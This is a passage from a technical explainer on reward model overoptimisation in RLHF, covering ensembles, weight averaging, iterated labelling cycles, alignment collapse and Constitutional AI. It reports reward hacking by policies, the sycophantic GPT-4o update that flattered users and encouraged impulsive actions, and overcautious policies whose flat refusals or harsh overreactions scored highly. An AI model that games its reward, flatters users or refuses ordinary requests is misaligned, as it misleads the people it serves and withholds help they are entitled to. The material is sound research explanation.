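If several reward models make different errors, their disagreement can reveal which scores to distrust. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They then combined the five scores in three ways. One was the mean, another was the lowest score, and the third was the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The example below uses a multiple of 0.5:

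| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 4.8 | 1.80 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Completion B | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

One mistaken score of 4.8 is enough to give A the higher mean. The two more cautious rules favour B.

Coste and colleagues tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores still led to it when the labels were noisy.

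With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. This comparison is the best evidence for keeping a small penalty alongside another remedy.

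Combining scores from different reward models requires care because each model's zero point is arbitrary. If one model scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, taking the lowest score means using only that model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the reward model's loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

They also pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on data similar to their training data, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 completions more than half the time.

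Reward models that share their pretraining make more similar errors, so combining them in an ensemble helps less. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of comparisons against the supervised fine-tuned model. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. But few developers can afford to pretrain a model five times for this purpose.

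Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent the long summaries or the lists, because all the members rewarded them. Ensembles can detect errors on which their members disagree, but far from the training data, the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the members' average reward, so independent errors disappear but any shared bias remains.

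### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models on every completion takes a lot of compute. WARM (weight averaged reward models) instead averages the weights of several reward models into one. This works only if the models all start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close enough for the average to be a working network.

Averaging the weights of reward models also behaves differently from averaging their scores in an ensemble. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues show that if a share p of training runs learns a feature, its influence is proportional to p when the scores are averaged and to p² when the weights are averaged. Suppose 90% of runs learn to value accuracy and 10% learn a quirk from mislabelled examples. Accuracy then has 9 times the influence of the quirk if the scores are averaged, and 81 times if the weights are. In tests with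 a quarter of the labels flipped, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble. However, a bias that every run learns has p = 1, so squaring p does not reduce its influence.

On summarisation, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by the large language model that had also labelled the training data. The best penalty coefficient was lower with WARM than with a single reward model, so the policy could safely move further from its starting point.

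WARM delayed the decline in quality, as measured by a separate, larger reward model, but did not prevent it. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline further but did not raise peak quality, possibly because the extra four were individually less accurate. Ramé and colleagues compared WARM with an ensemble of only two models, so their results don't show how it compares with a larger ensemble.

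### Stopping in time

A developer can also keep a checkpoint from before the decline, but it is hard to find because the proxy reward is still rising at that point. Another reward model may not help much if it shares the first one's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues measured less reward hacking when they evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons than when they used a general language model that had not seen those data.

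*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) builds the stopping point into the objective. The method is for rewards that combine several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of quality and useful only up to a certain score, called its proxy point. Training adjusts the weight on each reward model instead of maximising a fixed sum. The weight, a Lagrange multiplier, increases while the score is below the proxy point and decreases when the score is above it. Moskovitz and colleagues found that keeping each score within its useful range improved the results.

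The method still needs a trustworthy measure to locate the proxy points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a version with a single reward model. It first trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted their scores against those of a gold reward model. In practice, human ratings would have to replace the gold model's scores. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a way to search for the points during a single run, which avoids the preliminary runs but still requires a good evaluation.

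### Discounting doubtful updates

Recent methods try to estimate how far each score can be trusted. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a new kind of reward model that predicts a distribution of possible scores for each completion. A formula then turns that distribution into a single reward for training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) propose SignCert-PO, which works with an existing reward model and has the strongest results among the recent remedies covered here.

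The method concentrates on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether an update makes a completion more or less likely. Ono and colleagues ask how much the weights in the reward model's last layer, which turn a completion's representation into a score, would have to change to reverse the sign. If A is the advantage and D is the distance between the completion's representation and the average for its group, the smallest change that could do so is:

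Δ = |A| / D

The program then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two completions both have an advantage of 0.6, with representations at distances of 2 and 8 from the group average. Δ is then 0.3 for the first and 0.075 for the second. With ε = 0.06, the first keeps 80% of its advantage and the second keeps 20%. An unusual completion therefore needs a larger advantage to have the same effect. If Δ is smaller than ε, the multiplier is negative and the update reverses direction.

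SignCert-PO achieved the highest win rate in most settings in tests with gold reward models on summarisation and general instructions. The alternatives included Dr. GRPO without any protection, an ensemble with a variance penalty, and two other recent methods. SignCert-PO needs no additional reward models and no access to the original comparisons.

Shared biases are probably a weakness here too. If a reward model gives long answers much higher scores, a small change in its last layer will not reverse that advantage, so the method will treat it as reliable. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current completions and retraining the reward model can correct such a bias, provided the labellers don't share it.

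### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its own explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

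Adding a useful signal can make the reward favour flattery over frankness. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.64. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI did not publish its weights. It said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

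OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such a trial is a poor check for sycophancy, because users who give flattery a thumbs-up may also prefer a flattering model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

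By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised changes to the core training techniques. OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and said it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

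## Repeating the cycle: new comparisons, new reward model, new policy

The most direct remedy for overoptimisation is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's completions. By then, reinforcement learning has moved the policy towards completions that score higher than almost anything in the reward model's training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the scores become less reliable because the training data contains so few high-scoring examples.

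They demonstrated the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one of these models. Early in training, both models gave the policy's answers similar scores, but later the model not used to train the policy gave lower ones. The policy had learned to exploit errors specific to the reward model it was trained against. This test would not detect errors that both models share.

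New comparisons supply evidence that the reward model's earlier training data lacked. In the earlier example, the policy wrote 800 words where 150 would do. If labellers now compare answers of both lengths and choose the shorter, retraining on those comparisons can teach the reward model where its rule about length stops working.

New comparisons can correct a fault only if the answers being compared differ in that respect. If the policy writes 800 words every time, both answers in every pair are equally long, and no choice between them can show that 800 words is too many. This could easily happen, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied. Bai and colleagues partly addressed the loss of variety by collecting comparisons from several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

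### The outer cycle as an algorithm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the cycle as an algorithm that leaves three choices open. The current policy is at first the supervised fine-tuned model. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes two completions to each prompt in a set.
2. Labellers choose the better completion in each pair, which produces a new batch of comparisons.
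3. The developers choose which comparisons to keep for training, from this batch and earlier ones.
4. They train a new reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint every time.
5. They choose which reward models to combine into the score, from this round and earlier ones.
6. They choose which policy to restart from.
7. They train that policy against the score, and it becomes the current policy for the next round.

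| Choice | Option | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest batch only | Discards older evidence |
| | All batches pooled | The training set grows every round |
| | A fixed-size sample from all batches | Discards part of every batch |
| Reward models | Latest only | Uses earlier rounds only through the comparisons |
| | Mean or lowest score across rounds | Several models have to score every completion |
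| | One model with averaged weights | The models learned from quite different data |
| Starting policy | Supervised fine-tuned model | Discards the previous round's policy training |
| | Previous round's policy | Keeps its faults and its drift |
| | A point between the last round's start and end | Keeps some of both |

The last option averages the two policies weight by weight. With an even average, a weight that was 0.2 at the start of the previous round and 0.6 at the end starts the new round at 0.4.

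Pooling requires more computation but no extra labelling. With 1,000 new comparisons per round, four rounds of pooling train reward models on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, or 10,000 in total. Training each model on only the latest batch would use 4,000 in total.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the first such cycles for a general assistant, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. They pooled old and new comparisons and trained new reward models and policies in every round. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic typically completed a round each week, and that crowdworkers talked to the newest models and supplied the next comparisons.

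The KL penalty had little effect in these runs. At a coefficient of 0.001, even a divergence of 100 nats, which was more than typical, would subtract only 0.1 from the reward, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Fresh data was therefore the main protection against a stale reward model.

The first comparison favoured the repeated cycle, but the policy from that cycle also had about 20% more data and better training settings. A controlled test therefore used two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first learned mostly from comparisons of answers from models that had not been through reinforcement learning. The second learned from an equal mix of those early comparisons, comparisons from models that used a reward model to select their answers, and comparisons from policies trained in earlier rounds. One policy was then trained against each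 reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mix, so the benefit did not come from having more data.

Crowdworkers' choices also became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with them on 74% of the early comparisons, 70% of those with selected answers and 67% of those from trained policies. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies still did not match the reward models' predictions, so the cycle had reduced the problem but not solved it.

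New comparisons also help only if labellers answer the right question. Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. For prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, crowdworkers had been choosing the *more* harmful of two replies. Their choices taught the reward model what to avoid but not what an excellent reply looks like, so a flat refusal was enough for a very high score. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed it, and Bai and colleagues planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply in future.

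### Rejection sampling and Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, went through five successive RLHF versions. Touvron, Martin and colleagues report in *Llama 2* that they relied on rejection sampling up to the fourth version, then added PPO, starting from a model already trained with rejection sampling.

Rejection sampling selects completions the same way as best-of-n but uses the selected completions as training data, often only those that pass a threshold. Supervised fine-tuning then treats them like demonstrations. If four completions score 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.5 and the threshold is 3, the program keeps only the last. RLOO would learn from all four, making the first two less probable and the last more probable.

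The method is simple because it needs no value model, probability ratios or clipping. A smaller model can also learn from completions that a large model generates. The main weakness is that the completions are usually generated before fine-tuning begins. PPO collects new ones as the policy changes, so it can build on improvements within a single round.

Llama 2 also shows why older data are worth keeping. Its third version learned only from the second version's samples and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues then began to include the best samples from all earlier versions. They also kept about 1.5 million public comparisons in the reward model's data throughout, as Xiong and colleagues note.

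By 2026, leading models go through many more than five such steps, according to Lambert, but their developers have not published the full details.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents its rounds, describing 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by April 2025.

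For each version, the developers gathered recent conversations, had annotators compare alternative replies, and trained new 70-billion-parameter reward models. They rebuilt the rejection-sampling data from the latest conversations and trained a new policy using supervised fine-tuning, then a small amount of DPO, then reinforcement learning. Each policy started from Llama 3.1 rather than from the previous policy, so it built on earlier rounds through the data.

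The developers filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to rely on these features. However, the filter also removes contrasts that could show when a reply is too long. The developers monitored length and other stylistic habits separately.

Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased use of the product in week-long randomised tests. The exception was version 12, for which the number of people using the chatbots barely changed and use per active user fell by 2.9%. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%.

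Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the reward model. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, aim for a win rate of about 60% and try to stay below 65%. Limiting the gain per round is similar to early stopping, with a new reward model replacing the current one before it becomes unreliable. The next three versions were trained under this rule and improved engagement again, although a threshold based on one failure is only a rough guide.

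These tests measured engagement rather than the quality of answers. Repeating the cycle keeps the reward model closer to what the developers measure, so if users come back more often to a chatbot that flatters them, new data will not correct the flattery.

### Testing the three choices

Companies rarely vary one part of the cycle at a time, so Wolf and colleagues used a simulation to do this. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. Each experiment had four rounds. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps, with a KL penalty so weak that a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 units. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random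 seeds.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances under all three ways of choosing comparisons, when the policy restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model. Two of the three methods kept the number of comparisons constant, so fresh completions helped even without more data, as in Anthropic's controlled test.

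Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest batch alone, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by providing more data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also found that a mixture of old and new comparisons gave a better policy than either alone.

Combining reward models from different rounds helped little with the 70-million-parameter models. By the fourth round, taking the mean or the lowest of the reward models' scores worked almost as well as pooling the comparisons with the larger models. Pooling is still simpler, because only one reward model has to run during policy training.

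The safest starting policy was the supervised fine-tuned model. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long training had made their answers less varied, which left reinforcement learning with fewer good answers to reinforce. Starting from a policy partway between these two led to steady improvement but did not rescue the worst runs, so a better reward model can fail to repair a policy that has already overoptimised.

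The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every design. Like Gao and colleagues' experiments, the simulation leaves out the errors of real labellers. If human or AI labellers share a bias, every round will train the new reward model on it again.

### When retraining reinforces an error

The policy's completions become training data for the next reward model, so the policy influences the scores it will receive later. Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores this influence because it treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what training would maximise if it took the influence into account. They call it the effective reward. In words, it is the current score plus the effect that training on this completion would have on the policy's average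 score:

r_eff(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

g = E[∇_φ r(x, y)]

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ · ∇_φ ℓ(x, y)

Here φ stands for the reward model's weights and ℓ for its loss on one example. The vector g is the direction of change in φ that raises the policy's average score fastest. I(x, y) is an influence function, a statistical tool for calculating how a fitted model's weights shift when one example counts slightly more. H contains the second derivatives of the total loss and accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights.

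A very simple reward model shows what the formula does. Suppose that its score is one weight, w, times the length of the answer in hundreds of words. The policy writes 100-word answers half the time, with a true quality of 4, and 300-word answers the other half, with a true quality of 2. Suppose also that the reward model learns from quality ratings by minimising half the squared error. The best fit is then w = 1. In this case g is the average length, 2, and H is the average squared length, 5:

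| Answer | True quality | Score | Influence on w | Added term (2 × influence) | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 4 | 1 | +0.6 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| 300 words | 2 | 3 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 1.8 |

The long answer has a higher score than the short one but a lower effective reward. The reward model overrates long answers, so training on them lowers w and therefore the policy's future scores.

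Ordinary training raises the score by moving the policy towards 300-word answers. Once the policy writes nothing else, retraining sets w to 0.67. Long answers then score 2, which is correct, and a short answer would score only 0.67. The reward model is now accurate on everything the policy writes, but it still wrongly ranks long answers above short ones, so further training doesn't move the policy back. Gauthier and colleagues call this self-reinforcing failure alignment collapse. Errors can also persist because the policy may have found another overrated kind of answer by the time retraining has corrected the first.

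### The proposed correction

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds γ times the extra term to the policy's objective, where γ sets the strength of the correction. Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large reward model, so they drop it and use each completion's own gradient in place of the average g. For a reward model trained on quality ratings, the term becomes:

correction = −(r − U) · ‖∇_φ r‖²

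U is the true quality. The correction lowers the reward of overrated completions and raises that of underrated ones. Since U is unknown in practice, a "lookahead" version estimates the error from the last reward model update. If retraining has just lowered a completion's score, the old score was probably too high. A similar formula for comparisons uses the gap between two scores.

The simplified term is also a safer objective than the exact formula it approximates. The exact formula favours any completion that would make the next reward model score the policy higher, even where the higher score is wrong, so a policy that accounts for retraining could in principle learn to manipulate it. The simplified term depends only on the error on the completion itself.

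Gauthier and colleagues tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short completions to one prompt, the program selected one by its score, and the policy trained on it. The program also used the selected completion to update the last layer of a small reward model, with a frozen copy of the Llama model supplying the preferences. A separate AI judge then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

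| Comparison | FPO wins | Ordinary training wins | Ties | FPO's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% overstates what a developer could expect, because this version consulted the source of the labels when selecting completions and ordinary training did not. The lookahead version, which did not have this advantage, has a win rate of 52.5% when each tie counts as half a win. The difference is significant at the 5% level in the one-sided test that Gauthier and colleagues report (p = 0.029), but would narrowly miss that level in a two-sided test. These results all come from one training seed, so they are weak evidence of a small benefit.

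The derivation assumes that the reward model trains almost to completion between policy updates and that its loss has a single best solution. The second assumption fails for ordinary neural networks. Gauthier and colleagues checked a small network at 81 points and found the required curvature at none of them. The term without H⁻¹ still pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as the exact version, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means identical directions).

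### Why retraining helped in one study and failed in another

Wolf and colleagues found that repeating the cycle made reward models more reliable, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it can make their errors persist. The results are compatible because the studies' designs differed in ways that both groups found important.

How much old data the reward model trains on is probably the main factor. In a small simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, ordinary training ended far from the best policy when the reward model trained on only the 50 most recent examples. Increasing this to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every example let ordinary training approach the best policy without any correction. Wolf and colleagues' best design also kept every comparison. Old data preserve evidence about answers that the policy no longer writes, which retraining on only recent data loses when the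 policy narrows.

The reward model's capacity matters too. In the one-weight example, no amount of data would help, because the model cannot represent that shorter is better. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Wolf and colleagues also got better results with larger reward models.

Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model before each round also breaks the loop, because the policy does not inherit behavior learned in the previous round. Wolf and colleagues' safest policies were trained this way. When policies continued from the previous round with a fixed-size sample of comparisons, they collapsed, much as Gauthier and colleagues' analysis would suggest. A developer who keeps all comparisons, uses a capable reward model and restarts the policy has removed most of the conditions for alignment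 collapse. FPO would matter more where those precautions are too expensive.

### Moving the reference policy between rounds

Between rounds, a developer can also reset the reference policy to a copy of the latest policy. This decision is separate from choosing which weights the policy starts the next round with. Nie and colleagues updated the reference policy gradually, using a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints.

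Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why resets can make optimisation easier. They measure coverage by how many samples a policy needs, on average, to produce a best possible answer:

C = E[1 / π(best answers | x)]

If a policy writes a best answer one time in six, C is 6. Training can make C much worse even while the average reward rises. Suppose completions X, Y and Z have rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. One exact gradient step on the logits, with a learning rate of 1, raises the average reward from 0.73 to 0.76 but lowers the probability of Z, the best completion, from 10% to 9.7%. Y gains the most probability because the policy already writes it so often, and part of that gain comes from Z.

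Audrey Huang and colleagues use the term "coverage collapse" for a severe case of this. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples to find the best answer, but REINFORCE first makes that answer extremely rare. The gradient then almost vanishes, and the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. This happens even with exact gradients, so unlucky sampling is not the cause.

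A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy does not prevent it. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after the best answer has become very rare. With resets, the penalty can stay strong because each round needs only a small improvement. Running t fully optimised rounds at β leads to the same policy as one round at β/t (see the section on the distance penalty), and the probability of the best answers never falls along the way.

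Approximate solutions are enough as long as the errors are small. The number of rounds needed is then β · log(2C) / ε, with C measured on the starting model. For C = 6, β = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 50 rounds.

The theory covers simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, as well as the method Moonshot AI used for Kimi K1.5 and K2, which resets its reference policy without an explicit penalty. The full guarantees hold for policies that adjust weights on fixed features, with each answer treated as a single unit.

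The larger gap for RLHF is that the theory assumes a fixed and correct reward. With a flawed reward model, the highest-scoring answers may not be the best ones, and resets help the policy reach them faster while letting it drift further from the starting model. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, policies that continued from the previous round drifted increasingly far from the supervised fine-tuned model and ended up much worse. Resets therefore suit a reward that stays reliable, or a cycle that replaces the reward model before the policy overoptimises it. Resetting to a policy that has already overoptimised would carry its faults into the new baseline.

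### Updating the reward model at every step

Full rounds are slow, and the reward model becomes outdated between them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, which updates part of the reward model after every policy update. Besides the text, the reward model receives the policy's hidden states, the internal representations the policy computes for each token. A small attention module extracts useful information from them. Only this module and the final scoring layer are updated, so the added overhead is small.

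R2M uses no new labels. For each prompt, it pairs the completions that the reward model scored highest and lowest, and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. Another loss term widens the differences between scores, because completions become more alike as training goes on.

Despite this circular procedure, R2M improved both the policy and the reward model. With RLOO, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.4% to 34.5%, while the model's answers became about 8% shorter. On Reddit summaries, it raised a Pythia model's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on separate comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

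The hidden states seem essential. When Zixuan Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the Llama model's win rate was 25.4%, lower than with an unchanged reward model. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, helped on AlpacaEval but lowered the win rate on summaries to 66.9%. They explain the hidden states' benefit by suggesting that the policy's deeper layers already contain information related to human preferences, which the reward model can learn to use.

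R2M can therefore help a reward model adapt to a changing policy, but it cannot independently detect a mistaken preference. If the reward model overrates long answers, R2M will often construct comparisons that favor the longer answer, and the update will strengthen the error. Correcting the error requires a judgment from outside the loop, by a person or another AI system.

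## Training the reward model on comparisons made by an AI

An AI system can supply that outside judgment by taking over the labellers' job. In standard RLAIF, a language model, the AI labeller, chooses the better of two completions by the policy. The AI therefore enters before the reward model is trained, and the reinforcement learning step is the same as in RLHF. (An AI judge can also score completions during reinforcement learning without a trained reward model, which the next section covers.)

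The AI labeller runs only when the developer collects comparisons, so the developer can use a large, slow model as the labeller and train a smaller reward model to imitate its judgments across millions of completions.

People still do part of the work:

| Step in a round | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Write the prompts | People, sometimes with models | People, sometimes with models |
| Write the completions | Policy | Policy |
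| Decide what counts as better | People | People |
| Choose the better completion | People | AI labeller, sometimes with people |
| Train the reward model | Same procedure | Same procedure |
| Optimise the policy | Same procedure | Same procedure |
| Check the result | People and AI judges | People and AI judges |

The most important difference between RLHF and RLAIF is how the developers' instructions shape the comparisons. In RLHF, human labellers interpret the instructions with their own judgment, whereas in RLAIF the instructions go into the AI labeller's prompt, so a few sentences can affect every comparison.

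### Constitutional AI: critique and revision

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic project that aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. They also wanted to avoid the flat refusals of Anthropic's earlier assistant. Correcting those refusals with human labels would have required collecting new labels, whereas an AI labeller can judge the same answers again under a reworded principle.

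The method has two stages, and only the second is RLAIF. Lambert notes that the paper's title initially confused people about how the two ideas were related.

The first stage starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complies with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The program then prompts the model to point out what is harmful in its answer, and the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next, the program prompts the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the hacking. The program repeats this critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing one of the 16 principles at random each time.

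Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the rest. Four revisions per prompt gave about 731,000 revised answers. The researchers added about 271,000 ordinary helpful answers to human-written requests, then used supervised fine-tuning to train a pretrained model on the whole set. This stage uses no comparisons or reward model. It is meant to give reinforcement learning a starting policy that already writes some good answers to harmful requests.

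The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques themselves were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they revised without writing one. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

### Constitutional AI: from probabilities to soft labels

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, the AI labeller, receives the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers, marked A and B. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The labeller's prompt also contains several worked examples. The prompt ends just before the labeller's choice, and the program reads the probabilities the labeller gives to A and B as the next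 token.

The program rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the labeller gives A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.15, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. This is a soft label, whereas a human choice normally gives a hard label of 1 or 0. If p is the label for A, and q is the probability that the reward model gives to A being preferred, the loss becomes:

loss = −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

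The loss is lowest when q equals p. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that happens when the score gap between A and B is log(p / (1 − p)):

| Label for A | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 | No limit |

With a hard label, a wider gap always lowers the loss on that pair, even if the labeller only slightly favoured A. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspect this was because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 75% probability were right about 75% of the time.

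*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* also tested asking the labeller to reason step by step before choosing. On 438 test comparisons, this made larger models more accurate, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But it made the soft labels much less informative. The reasoning usually ended by naming the answer the labeller judged better, so the probability of that answer's letter was then close to 1. That probability mostly reflected what the labeller had just written, and was a poor guide to whether the reasoning was sound.

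Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the labels, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest limit. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 helped slightly, and 0.4 to 0.6 helped more. Without clamping, the trained policies gave more extreme answers. This may be because, as the table shows, a label of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a score gap of 4.60 between two answers, while a label of 0.60 trains it toward a gap of only 0.41. The drawback is that with the narrower range almost every label becomes 0.4 or 0.6, so an obvious case counts no more than a close one.

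The final reward model learned jointly from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by the AI labeller, one for each harmful prompt, and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. AI labels made up 57% of the total. The human comparisons trained the reward model to score useful answers highly, since a reward for harmlessness alone could favour refusing everything. Reinforcement learning then used the same settings as Anthropic's earlier work, on the existing prompts and almost a million more model-generated ones.

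### What the constitutional policies gained

Crowdworkers talked with the policies and made about 18,400 comparisons across 24 versions. They found the policies trained with AI harmlessness labels significantly more harmless than those trained with human labels, and more harmless than the model from the first stage. The policies were almost never evasive. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the labelling made them slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

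The AI labels had an advantage in this comparison because they matched the aim of the final test better than the human labels did. The test instructions told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, but the human harmlessness labels came from an earlier period, when crowdworkers' choices had favoured evasive answers. The result is good evidence that developers can redirect training by rewriting principles, but weaker evidence that an AI labeller judges harm better than people do.

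The policies also overoptimised when trained for too long, reacting too harshly to harmful prompts or adding stock phrases. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

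### The same comparisons with human and AI labels

A cleaner test changes only who labels the completions. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, relabel public sets of human comparisons. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The policies and reward models were all versions of PaLM 2 Extra Small, a much smaller model than the labeller.

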